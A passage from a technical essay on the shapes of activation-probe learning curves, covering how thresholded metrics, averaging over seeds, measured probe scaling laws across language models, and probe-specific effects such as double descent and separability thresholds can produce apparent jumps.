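| 1,000 | 36 | 0.901 | 0.734 |
| 3,162 | 248 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| 10,000 | 465 | 0.918 | 0.883 |
| 100,000 | 604 | 0.928 | 0.917 |

In a test set of 10,000 items, the probe first predicts a positive at around n = 430. By then, as the AUROC column shows, its ranking of positives above negatives has been improving over more than a tenfold increase in n. The accuracy curve accelerates even on a linear axis, gaining about 0.08 points per thousand added examples between n = 316 and n = 1,000, then 0.29 between n = 1,000 and n = 3,162. The table slightly overstates the probe's performance because it assumes the probe estimates its direction as well as it would from balanced data. If the probe has to estimate the two class means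 separately, 1,000 examples with 10% positives are only as informative as about 360 balanced ones.

The best-known treatment of this problem, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), concerns model size instead of probe data. A language model's average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly. If a task counts an answer as correct only when all L tokens are right, and errors are roughly independent, the score is p^L. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score on a five-token answer goes from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), instead falls linearly as p rises.

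"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models on arithmetic problems. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump in the largest models, but edit distance, which counts the tokens that need correcting, improved smoothly for the same outputs. With a larger test set, even the small models scored above chance, so part of the flat start had come from a test set too small to detect low accuracy. Probes have the same problem, since an accuracy of 0.535 is indistinguishable from chance on 100 test items but clearly above it on 10,000.

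The rest of their evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks. At most five of its 39 metrics showed possible emergence, and two accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand. One of these two requires an exact match with the target text, and the other checks only whether the correct option gets the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the second metric with the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) for the LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared. They also produced an apparent jump in image-reconstruction networks, whose squared error improved smoothly, by scoring them on the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off.

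"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns about selection. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations, and a few will show a jump by luck. A probing study that searches over layers, token positions and concepts runs the same risk.

For probes, a pass mark is the cut-off most likely to cause trouble. Suppose a study probes 100 concepts with s between 0.9 and 1.1 (and d = 4,096), and counts how many reach an accuracy of 0.70. Hardly any pass at n = 1,000 and all of them pass at n = 2,600, although their average accuracy rises only from 0.67 to 0.73.

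Some thresholded scores still rise smoothly. Accuracy on balanced classes counts each item as right or wrong, yet the curve in the first table is smooth because different items cross the boundary at different training-set sizes. A sudden rise appears when many items, or many concepts, cross together. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, found a similar pattern in language models. They measured how often the correct token was the model's top choice, which is an all-or-nothing score for each token. Across 24 models, the negative logarithm of that frequency fell smoothly as a power of model size. A sudden rise appeared only when they required several tokens in a row to be right.

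### Jumps that survive a change of score

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence came from the analysis, not that emergence is impossible. Later work has found cases that remain under a smoother score, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) addressed the argument directly by plotting language model checkpoints' scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks against pretraining loss. Accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose. The probability of the correct option followed the same pattern, and the Brier score improved at the same point. The jumps that Baherwani and colleagues saw during pretraining were likewise in the probability of the correct token, which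 has no cut-off.

The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench also has a weakness. It divides the range of the scores by the median step between neighbouring models, so it can miss a jump when a curve has few points. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the statistic is only 8.5, too low to count as emergence even though the last step is 70 points. The same would happen on a learning curve with four training-set sizes.

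These surviving jumps all come from models whose weights differ along the axis, so they cannot show that a probe on a frozen model should jump. They do show that a real jump can remain after switching to a continuous score. If a probe's accuracy improves suddenly but its AUROC and log-loss do not, the jump came from the threshold, while a sudden improvement in all three needs another explanation.

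### Averaging over training draws

A plotted learning curve is usually an average over several training draws, and the average can have a different shape from every individual curve.

If each draw jumps straight from chance to its ceiling, but at its own n, the average accuracy at any n is chance plus the height of the jump times the share of draws that have already jumped. This average is exactly a Hill curve if the logarithms of the n values at which the draws jump follow a logistic distribution. A smooth average can therefore come from draws that all improve gradually or from draws that all jump suddenly.

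Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in models trained from different random seeds. They trained small transformers of several sizes to add numbers, with hundreds of models at each size, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the mean rose much more evenly because the share of successful models was growing. For some seeds, the score jumped sharply with size, while for others it followed a nearly straight line.

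The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous loss. They also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when the researchers made 80 copies, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained them further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. With 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above chance. Much of that split concerns the answer format, since the low group failed to produce valid choices at all, so the accuracy figures overstate the difference in knowledge.

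The spread in probe accuracy between draws at one n can distinguish gradual improvement from jumps that occur at a different n in each draw. In the Gaussian baseline, different draws of 1,000 examples give true accuracies with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, and a test set of 10,000 items adds about 0.5 points of noise. If each draw instead jumped from 0.50 to 0.84 at its own n, the standard deviation would be 17 points at the size where half had jumped. Three draws are too few to show this reliably, because at that size all three would land at the same level a quarter of the time. Plotting every draw as a separate dot makes the difference obvious.

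Nested draws show more than independent ones here, because each shuffle of the pool gives a complete curve that shows where any jump happens. With a fresh draw at every n, the researcher sees only two clusters of dots and cannot follow any one training set across the gap. The median is a poor substitute for either plot because it jumps from one cluster to the other once half the draws have succeeded, even if the share of successes is growing slowly.

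Averaging over concepts makes the rise more gradual in the same way. Suppose two concepts have curves with g = 2 and half-way sizes of 100 and 10,000. Their average needs a 400-fold increase in n to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, about the same as the Gaussian baseline. With only two concepts, a plateau in the middle would reveal the two separate rises. With a hundred concepts whose half-way sizes are spread evenly over that range, the average would be one long, gentle slope.

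## Learning curves measured on language models

Wu and Wei measured probe learning curves on 20 language models. Most of their curves resemble the smooth Hill curve with g = 1, although a few steps are steeper than any on that curve. The training-set size at which a curve starts to rise sharply depends so heavily on the type of probe that it cannot be used to tell when a model acquires a representation.

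### The experiment

The six datasets cover truth, sycophancy, policy violation, general harm, jailbreak and prompt injection. The truth pairs come from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts, and cover 37 relations, such as where someone was born or which army they served in. Each false answer is true of someone else. No relation appears in both the training and the test data, so the probe is tested on kinds of fact it was not trained on.

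The sycophancy dataset turns the same facts into short conversations. A user asserts the true or the false version in one of ten formats, from a hesitant guess to an appeal to authority, and the assistant agrees in the same words either way. The probe has to distinguish agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. Wu and Wei kept only the 71,708 pairs that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, judged correctly, because agreeing with a false claim might otherwise reflect ignorance instead of deference.

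The models are base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chat assistant. Seven come from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 13 come from Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3.

The last-token probe is a penalised logistic regression on one layer's activations at the final token of the prompt. The all-layer probe uses the activations from every layer at every token, smooths the token scores and takes the highest. On the 7B model it has 100,352 weights, against 3,584 for the last-token probe. The last-token procedure selects the layer separately for each training draw, so points at different n on its curves may reflect different layers, a problem the all-layer curves don't have.

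Wu and Wei trained both probes at the same ten training-set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, with three seeds each. Error is again 1 − AUROC, so chance error is 0.5.

### The size law and the label law

With a million labels, the error falls as a power of model size:

E(P) = A · P^(−α),

where P is the number of parameters in billions. For the all-layer probe on truth in Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 0.86. No model lies more than 0.012 from this line. In the other families, a doubling multiplies the error by between 0.76 (Qwen3.5) and 0.93 (Ministral-3).

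The label law describes how the error falls from chance towards that floor:

E(P, n) = E(P) + (0.5 − E(P)) · B / (B + n√P).

The last fraction is the share of the distance the probe has yet to cover. It equals one minus a Hill curve with g = 1 and a half-way size of B/√P, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share. For truth in Qwen2.5, B is about 3,400.

The law fits the overall shape of the curves better than their details. On truth in Qwen2.5, the typical gap (root mean square) between fitted and measured error is 0.030, and the largest is 0.115. On general harm, the largest gap is 0.122. Someone looking for a jump would want to detect an unexpected rise of about 0.12 in AUROC, so a good overall fit does not rule out a jump.

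Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the error of the next larger one. At the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, but over whole learning curves only 47% were.

The shape of the label law was chosen by comparing six curves for the share of the distance covered. Each model had its own constants. In the table, h is a fitted scale, and it equals the half-way size only for the Hill curves.

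| Curve | Constants per model | Miss on truth, Qwen2.5 | Median miss over ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill with g = 1, n/(n + h) | 1 | 0.0165 | 0.0182 |
| Exponential, 1 − e^(−n/h) | 1 | 0.0275 | 0.0299 |
| Hyperbolic tangent, tanh(n/h) | 1 | 0.0322 | 0.0341 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.0654 | 0.0679 |
| Hill with g fitted | 2 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 |
| Weibull, 1 − e^(−(n/h)^g) | 2 | 0.0179 | 0.0173 |

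The ten settings are truth in each of the five families and the other five tasks on Qwen2.5. Among the curves with one constant, the Hill curve fits best in nine settings, and the exponential fits best in the tenth, sycophancy. All six candidate curves are smooth, so the comparison cannot show whether a curve with a break would have fit better.

### The half-way size depends on the probe

These are the half-way sizes on truth for the seven Qwen2.5 models:

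| Model | All-layer probe, fitted to each model | All-layer probe, B/√P | Last-token probe, fitted to each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 | 1,788 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,760 | 395 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,950 | 127 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,240 | 99 |
| 14B | 846 | 890 | 65 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 600 | 63 |
| 72B | 243 | 400 | 15 |

For the all-layer probe, the half-way size does not fall steadily with model size. The 7B and 32B models each need more labels than the next smaller model, and both have a higher error at a million labels than the size law predicts. The fits take the floor from that law, so a floor that is too low may explain part of the increase in their half-way sizes. The last-token half-way size for the 72B model is an extrapolation below the smallest training set, which had 32 labels.

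On the 7B model, the last-token probe gets halfway to its ceiling with 99 labels. At 1,000 labels, the fitted curves put it about four fifths of the way to its ceiling and the all-layer probe about a third of the way. The last-token probe rises earlier, although it reads less of the model. An emergence reading of the all-layer curve alone would suggest that a representation of truth appears at around 2,000 labels, but the model is the same for both probes.

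The longer input is an obvious reason for the delay, since the half-way size is proportional to d in the Gaussian model, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The all-layer probe has 24 to 80 times as many weights as the last-token probe, depending on the model, while its half-way size is only 5 to 22 times as large.

The best probe also changes with n. When labels are scarce, the last-token probe leads at every Qwen2.5 size, by up to 0.28 AUROC. The all-layer probe overtakes it between about 3,000 and 32,000 labels. In a separate comparison on a single layer, Wu and Wei replaced the last token with a learned weighting of the final 64 positions. The last token was better with 100 labels, but the learned weighting became better at 316 labels on the 32B model, 1,000 on 7B and 3,162 on 1.5B. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference at a million labels.

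Take-off also depends on how the dataset presents a property. On the 7B model, the all-layer error fell to 0.20 after about 870 labels on sycophancy and 6,200 on truth, although both datasets use facts from the same source. Some of that gap presumably comes from the filter that removed facts the small model got wrong.

Even with the same probe and task, the half-way size varies a lot between models of similar size. At 8 billion parameters, the fitted laws for the all-layer probe on truth give half-way sizes of about 140 labels for Qwen3.5, 440 for Gemma-4, 510 for Ministral-3, 1,000 for OLMo-3 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. Training a base model into an assistant can also make the take-off happen with fewer labels. With the last-token probe on truth, the fitted half-way size is below 32 labels for all seven Qwen2.5-Instruct models. Their error was lower than the base-model laws predict at every size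 measured, by 0.084 on average.

Comparing half-way sizes between models is only meaningful if the probe, the data and the training procedure stay the same.

### How steep the curves are

Wu and Wei also fitted the steepness g, using one value for all model sizes in a setting. For comparison, the Gaussian baseline has a g of roughly 0.75 to 0.86, and only a g above 1 implies an inflection on a linear axis.

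| Task | Models | Probe | g | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Qwen2.5 | all-layer | 0.91 | 0.84–1.00 |
| Truth | Qwen3.5 | all-layer | 1.02 | 0.93–1.16 |
| Truth | Gemma-4 | all-layer | 0.94 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Truth | Ministral-3 | all-layer | 0.91 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Truth | OLMo-3 | all-layer | 0.81 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5 | all-layer | 0.94 | 0.88–1.01 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 | all-layer | 1.33 | 1.26–1.41 |
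| Policy violation | Qwen2.5 | all-layer | 0.73 | 0.72–0.74 |
| General harm | Qwen2.5 | all-layer | 0.42 | 0.42–0.42 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen2.5 | all-layer | 0.37 | 0.36–0.38 |
| Truth | Qwen2.5 | last-token | 0.61 | 0.58–0.64 |

The curves for general harm and prompt injection rise extremely slowly. With g = 0.42, n must increase more than 30,000-fold for a curve to go from 10% to 90% of its rise. A mixture of easy and hard examples would produce such a slope. The harmful requests come from 31 public collections, which is consistent with that explanation, but the fit alone cannot confirm it.

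Only sycophancy has a value clearly above 1. For the 7B model, its fitted curve reaches half its total rise at about 490 labels and has an inflection near 110 labels, after an eighth of the rise. Up to the inflection, each additional label should help more than the one before. This is weak evidence of a jump, for several reasons.

Wu and Wei computed the interval by resampling the three seeds at each size and refitting the curve 200 times, so it reflects only variation between seeds, not the choice of test relations or a badly chosen formula. Their interval for general harm is so narrow because the seeds barely differ on that task, yet the law with g = 1 misses one of the task's measurements by 0.122.

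Sharing g across the seven models also makes its estimate depend on the assumption that the half-way size falls as 1/√P. On sycophancy, an exponent of 0.28 fits the data better than the law's 0.5. Freeing that exponent reduces the typical miss from 0.030 to 0.023, whereas freeing g reduces it only to 0.026. Some of the apparent steepness could therefore come from errors in the assumed half-way sizes.

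Whether the fitted curve has an inflection depends on the assumed shape. An exponential curve has no inflection on a linear axis, and it fits the sycophancy data better than the Hill curve with g = 1. The exponential goes from 10% to 90% of its rise over a 22-fold increase in n, which is faster than the Hill curve with g = 1.33, which rises over a 27-fold increase.

An inflection at 110 labels would also be hard to see directly in the measurements. On the fitted 7B curve, the AUROC at 32 labels is only 0.004 below a straight line from chance at zero labels to the curve's value at 100. Near chance, an AUROC measured on 36,000 independent test items has a standard error of about 0.003, and variation between training draws adds to that.

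### Steps that a Hill curve with g = 1 cannot produce

Some individual steps suggest a sudden rise more strongly than the shared fit does. Wu and Wei interpolate between the sizes they measured to estimate how many labels each model needed to reach several target errors. With the 32B model, the all-layer probe on truth needed 4,700 labels for an error of 0.20, 6,800 for 0.15 and 9,900 for 0.10. All three figures lie between the neighbouring measured sizes of 3,162 and 10,000, which implies that the measured errors at those sizes were about 0.25 and 0.10.

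AUROC therefore rose by about 0.15 in one step. When n grows by a factor of 3.16, a Hill curve with g = 1 can cover at most 28% of the distance from chance to its ceiling, so it can rise by at most 0.14 even if the ceiling is a perfect score. The step is slightly too steep for any such curve. It also seems to explain why the label law's prediction for truth is furthest off at 3,162 labels, where the law predicts an error of 0.138, which is 0.115 below the reconstructed value.

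The same calculation for sycophancy on the 7B model gives a rise of roughly 0.19 to 0.27 between 316 and 1,000 labels. The range is wide because the published figures are rounded, but even its lower end exceeds 0.14.

Judged against a Hill curve with g = 1, these averages do contain jumps, but the jump on truth doesn't support an emergence reading. On the same 32B model, the simpler last-token probe was already scoring better just before the all-layer probe's steep rise, and it had the lower error until about 9,100 labels. The rise therefore looks like the all-layer probe catching up. The gain also didn't accelerate on a linear axis, averaging about 0.08 per thousand labels up to 3,162 labels and 0.02 per thousand after that.

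With only three seeds, the averages cannot show whether every draw rose or one draw moved much further than the others. The grid is also too coarse to show where the rise occurs between n = 3,162 and n = 10,000. Testing several sizes in that range, with perhaps 20 draws at each, would settle both questions for the 32B model.

The all-layer probe trained for four passes through the data when it had up to 10,000 labels and two passes when it had more, with a minimum of 12,000 updates. This change could create a kink in the curve just above 10,000 labels, where the all-layer probe first takes the lead on the four smallest Qwen2.5 models. But if each update used six or more examples, the minimum would apply on both sides of the change and the number of updates would stay the same. Neither of the steep steps described above crosses the 10,000-label boundary.

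### Curves from other studies

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also found that the type of probe affects how much training data it needs before its scores rise. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations on synthetic conversations to detect situations where a model's output could have serious consequences, then tested them on other datasets. A probe that averages over all tokens did best with small training sets. Attention and softmax probes, which weight some tokens more than others, needed a minimum amount of data before they reached the best scores. The softmax probe has no more weights than the averaging probe, so the number of weights can't explain its later rise.

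Training a probe on sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations does not necessarily help when examples are scarce. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, which might make a concept easier to find. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024. At each size, they used validation data to choose the best of several methods, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Adding those probes brought no meaningful average gain at any size, though the average could hide sudden rises in individual datasets.

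The property being probed can matter more than these changes to the probe. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports curves from 10 to 590 synthetic examples, with eight draws at each size; few other studies use more than three. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, cutting the training set from 590 to 80 examples lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for probes for high-stakes and harmful conversations, but by up to 0.21 for probes for instructions. The study attributes the difference to how many kinds of conversation the training set must cover. A late rise may therefore mean that the smaller training sets left out some of the necessary kinds.

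Curves that start well above chance show little about take-off. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes on six models had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels, 0.87 to 0.93 with 225 and 0.89 to 0.96 with 900. The scores rise smoothly and then level off, but any take-off would have happened below 90 labels. The models' ranking still changed, with Qwen3-4B highest at 90 labels and Qwen3-14B highest at 900.

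*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that a preference probe improved most between 250 and 500 examples, where the share of comparisons won or tied rose from about 77% to 81%. This four-point gain from doubling the examples is no larger than the Gaussian baseline's steepest gain per doubling, although the scores are not directly comparable. The 500-example mark is useful for deciding when to stop labelling, but it is not evidence of a threshold in the model.

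Larger models often need fewer examples, but not always. The 7B and 32B models in Wu and Wei's data are an exception. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found the tendency clearest with 1 to 10 positive examples, and it also found exceptions.

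## Jumps that come from the probe

Some probes produce a plateau, a dip or a sudden climb in accuracy on activations that the averaging probe learns smoothly, because of the way they compute their weights. An unpenalised probe performs poorly near the interpolation threshold, the training-set size n beyond which it can no longer fit its training labels exactly. Other probes have a true threshold in n, below which they learn almost nothing.

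### Least squares near n = d

Fitting a least-squares probe means coding each label y as +1 or −1 and finding the weight vector w that minimises the sum of (w·x − y)² over the training examples. With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of them.

The labels are never an exact linear function of the activations, so part of each label acts as noise, and an exact fit has to reproduce that noise. When n is far below d, a short w can do so. As n approaches d, each new example lies mostly within the directions that earlier examples already span. If the entries have variance 1, the part outside that span has a squared length of only about d − n. Fitting the new label's noise with such a small part takes a large weight. At n = d, exactly one w fits all the labels, and it is usually very long and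 mostly noise. Beyond n = d, no w fits all the labels, so the probe balances errors across examples, and their noise starts to cancel.

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works this out for a fixed d and a growing n. Let β be the true weights and σ² the variance of the label noise, with uncorrelated entries of variance 1. For large d, the squared error above the unavoidable σ² is about

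(1 − n/d)|β|² + σ² n/(d − n) for n < d,

σ² d/(n − d) for n > d.

The |β|² term is the error from directions that the training examples don't yet cover, and it shrinks steadily. The σ² terms are the variance caused by label noise, and this variance grows without limit as n approaches d from either side. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) prove the same limits without assuming Gaussian activations, and show that the formula for n > d also holds when the entries are correlated.

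In Nakkiran's example, d is 1,000, |β| is 1 and σ is 0.1. The error falls from 1 with no data to 0.19 at n = 900, then climbs back to 1 at n = 990. It falls to 0.1 at n = 1,100 and 0.01 at n = 2,000. His simulations, averaged over 50 trials, closely match these formulas. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error varies between training sets, so one can use confidence intervals to confirm that a larger training set did worse.

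### The dip as it appears on a learning curve

The formulas above give squared error, but a probe's accuracy depends only on the direction of w. In the Gaussian baseline, the averaging probe's accuracy is Φ(s/√(1 + d/(n s²))), where s is the separation between the classes. For unpenalised least squares, the same calculation multiplies the argument of Φ by √(1 − n/d) below n = d and by √(1 − d/n) above it. Both factors are zero at n = d, so accuracy falls all the way to chance. These are the values for d = 4,096 and s = 1:

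| n | Least squares, no penalty | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|
| 316 | 0.601 | 0.606 |
| 1,000 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.718 |
| 3,162 | 0.624 | 0.745 |
| 3,686 | 0.586 | 0.754 |
| 4,096 | 0.500 | 0.760 |
| 4,506 | 0.586 | 0.765 |
| 5,120 | 0.631 | 0.772 |
| 10,000 | 0.741 | 0.800 |
| 31,623 | 0.810 | 0.827 |

How much of this a researcher sees depends on the grid of training-set sizes. A grid that doubles from 32 includes 4,096, and the accuracies at 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 are 0.66, 0.50 and 0.72, a dip deep enough to make most people suspicious. A grid with two sizes per factor of ten gives 0.60, 0.65, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.81, which looks like a plateau followed by a 12-point rise. The averaging probe gains 5.5 points over the same step.

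A weaker signal makes the curve look even more like emergence. With s = 0.5, the accuracy of unpenalised least squares stays at or below 0.55 before n = d, then climbs to 0.62 at n = 4d and 0.67 at n = 16d. A reader would naturally describe that curve as "near chance until about 4,000 examples, then a steady rise", even though the averaging probe already reaches 0.59 by n = 4,096.

The direction of w itself improves after n = d, so AUROC rises together with accuracy. Changing the score therefore doesn't show that this kind of jump comes from the probe.

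### Logistic regression and separable training sets

For logistic regression, the important threshold is the training-set size at which a linear boundary can no longer classify every training example correctly. Below it, the weights of an unpenalised fit grow for as long as the optimiser runs.

In 1965, Cover located this threshold for balanced labels unrelated to the activations. When n and d are large, a linear boundary almost always exists if n is below 2d and almost never does if n is above 2d. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended the result to labels that follow a logistic model with Gaussian activations. Informative activations and unbalanced classes both make the training set easier to separate, so they raise the threshold above 2d. With uninformative activations and 90% of labels in one class, their formula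 gives a threshold of about 3.9d, or 16,000 examples when d is 4,096. This matched their simulations with 4,000 examples, in which every dataset was separable when n was below about 3.6d and none was when n was above about 4.2d. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves that a similar threshold exists for a wide range of other models with two outcomes.

A researcher who adds extra training-set sizes near 2d may therefore miss the threshold. In the Gaussian baseline with s = 1 and balanced classes, the same geometric argument gives a threshold of about 3.7d, or 15,000 examples.

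The curve is still misleading, although accuracy doesn't fall to chance at the threshold the way it does for least squares at n = d. Below the threshold, gradient descent gradually turns w towards the boundary with the widest margin. In the large-n, large-d equations for the Gaussian baseline, that boundary has an accuracy of 0.70 at n = d and 0.73 at 3.7d, so nearly four times as much data adds under three points. Accuracy then rises to about 0.81 by 8d, while the averaging probe gains less than two points over the same range.

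Log-loss changes more sharply than accuracy. While the training set is separable, the weights keep growing during training, which increases the loss on every test item the probe gets wrong. Once the training set is no longer separable, the weights settle at finite values and the test loss drops. In practice, the size of the drop depends partly on when the optimiser stopped.

### What a tuned penalty does

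A ridge penalty removes the dip by adding λ|w|² to the sum of squared errors. Each singular value c of the matrix of training activations measures how much the training examples vary along one direction. Unpenalised least squares multiplies the noise along that direction by 1/c, which becomes very large for some directions near n = d, where some values of c are close to zero. Ridge multiplies the noise by c/(c² + λ) instead, which goes to zero as c does.

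*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for linear regression on uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the expected test error never rises as n grows if the best λ is used at each n. The result holds for every d, n and set of true weights. Adding an example never lowers any value of c, and with the best λ, each direction's contribution to the error falls as its c increases.

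In that setting, the best λ is dσ²/|β|² for every n. In their example with d = 500, σ = 0.5 and |β| = 1, it is 125. Any larger penalty also gives an error that never rises, so a penalty that is too strong is safer for avoiding a false jump than one that is too weak, although it can reduce accuracy. When the inputs are correlated, the best λ can vary with n, which is one reason to choose it again for every training draw. Hastie and colleagues show that for large n and d, choosing λ by cross-validation works as well as knowing the best value.

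For very large λ, the ridge solution points in the same direction as the averaging probe. In the Gaussian baseline, a researcher who tunes λ for accuracy can therefore get the accuracies in the table's right-hand column instead of those in the left-hand one, provided the search covers large enough values. If cross-validation keeps choosing the largest λ in the range near n = d, the range is too narrow and part of the dip will remain.

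The guarantee does not hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a counterexample, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies with the input, in which even optimally tuned ridge gets worse with more data. They conjectured that tuned ridge never gets worse for correlated Gaussian inputs, and their numerical checks supported this, but they did not prove it. In their experiments, tuned penalties also removed the rise in error for random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

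### Finding the direction without labels

If a probe looks for the class direction without using labels, no penalty removes its threshold. Such a probe might take the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, and use a few labels only to decide which end is positive.

In the Gaussian baseline, the two class means add variance s² along the line between them, on top of the noise variance of 1. A standard result from random-matrix theory says when the first principal component can detect that extra variance. For large n and d, the component is essentially unrelated to the class direction until n exceeds d/s⁴. Above that size, the squared cosine of the angle between them is

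(1 − d/(n s⁴)) / (1 + d/(n s²)),

and the probe's accuracy is Φ(s · cosine).

With d = 4,096 and s = 1, the principal-components probe's accuracy stays at 0.5 up to n = 4,096, then reaches about 0.62 at 5,000 and 0.74 at 10,000. The labelled mean-difference probe reaches 0.67 with 1,000 examples, 0.77 with 5,000 and 0.80 with 10,000. The principal-components curve rises almost vertically from chance, and the grid, the score and the tuning don't cause this jump. But the jump doesn't show that the representation changed, because the labelled probe scored above chance on the same vectors with far fewer examples.

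This threshold depends heavily on the separation. It falls to 256 examples for s = 2 and rises to 65,536 for s = 0.5, so a modest difference between two models' activations can make the concept seem to appear at very different values of n. If topic or text length accounts for more variance in real activations than the concept does, the first component follows topic or length instead, and accuracy may stay near chance however large n becomes.

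### Sparse and non-linear probes

A sparse probe assumes that only k of the d entries matter. The usual choice is the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, studied when the Lasso picks out exactly the right entries, with the right signs. For linear regression on uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, the threshold is

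n = 2k ln(d − k) + k + 1.

As the problem grows, the probability of success goes to zero below this size and to one above it, provided the penalty is suitable and the true weights are not too small. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, the threshold is about 177 examples, 166 of them from the logarithmic term. Doubling d adds only 14 examples to this threshold but doubles the interpolation threshold.

Accuracy should rise less abruptly than the chance of selecting exactly the right entries, since a probe that finds seven of the ten already predicts fairly well. Also, the theorem concerns numerical outcomes rather than two classes. It is most relevant to probes on sparse-autoencoder features, where a concept might depend on only a few entries.

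Non-linear probes can have thresholds at much larger n. Suppose an example is positive when exactly one of two features is present (an exclusive-or). If the features are independent and each is present half the time, the two classes have the same mean, and a linear probe stays at chance for any n. A quadratic probe can succeed because it also receives the products of pairs of entries, but 4,096 entries have 8.4 million such pairs, and only one is relevant to the label.

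Consider­ing uncorrelated Gaussian entries, the label here depends on whether two of them have opposite signs. A probe that averages the label times the product of the two entries, for every pair, has an accuracy of only 0.55 after a million examples and needs about 60 million to reach 0.75. A method that uses the fact that only two directions matter can find them with on the order of d examples instead of d², so even this late rise depends partly on the probe.

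Kernel probes, which compare each new example with all the training examples, can produce several rises. For common kernels on high-dimensional, roughly uncorrelated inputs, theory predicts that the probe learns the linear part of the label when the number of training examples n is around the input dimension d, the pairwise products when n is around d², and the three-way products when n is around d³. If a label depends on both single features and pairs, accuracy rises twice, with a plateau in between. For d = 4,096, the second rise would need about 17 million examples, so it would rarely be visible. If the activations vary along only 50 directions, the second rise could come at a few thousand examples.

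### How often ordinary classifiers have such curves

Viering and Loog (2021) review cases in which more data makes a classifier worse or improves it abruptly in *The Shape of Learning Curves*. They call abrupt improvement a phase transition. Most of the theory about it concerns simple learners, such as the perceptron, when n and d are both very large. They trace the idea to a transition from memorising to generalising that occurs roughly when the learner has used its full capacity, which is close to the interpolation threshold.

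In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured how common ill-behaved learning curves are. Their Learning Curve Database covers 265 datasets, mostly tables of measurements, and 24 kinds of classifier. Training-set sizes start at 16 and grow by about 9% at a time, with 25 repeats at each size. They call a curve ill-behaved if its error rises significantly between any two sizes, or if it lies significantly above a straight line between two other points on the curve. They plot training-set size, n, on a linear axis, so the second condition detects stretches where each additional example helps more than the one before.

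About 14% of the curves were ill-behaved without feature scaling. At the significance level they used, noise alone could account for up to 5%. The rates varied widely between classifiers:

| Classifier | Ill-behaved, no scaling | Scaled to the range 0 to 1 | Standardised | With a peak in error, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.5% |
| Small neural network | 27.9% | 26.8% | 16.6% | 8.3% |
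| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| Nearest class mean | 7.9% | 21.5% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 1.5% |

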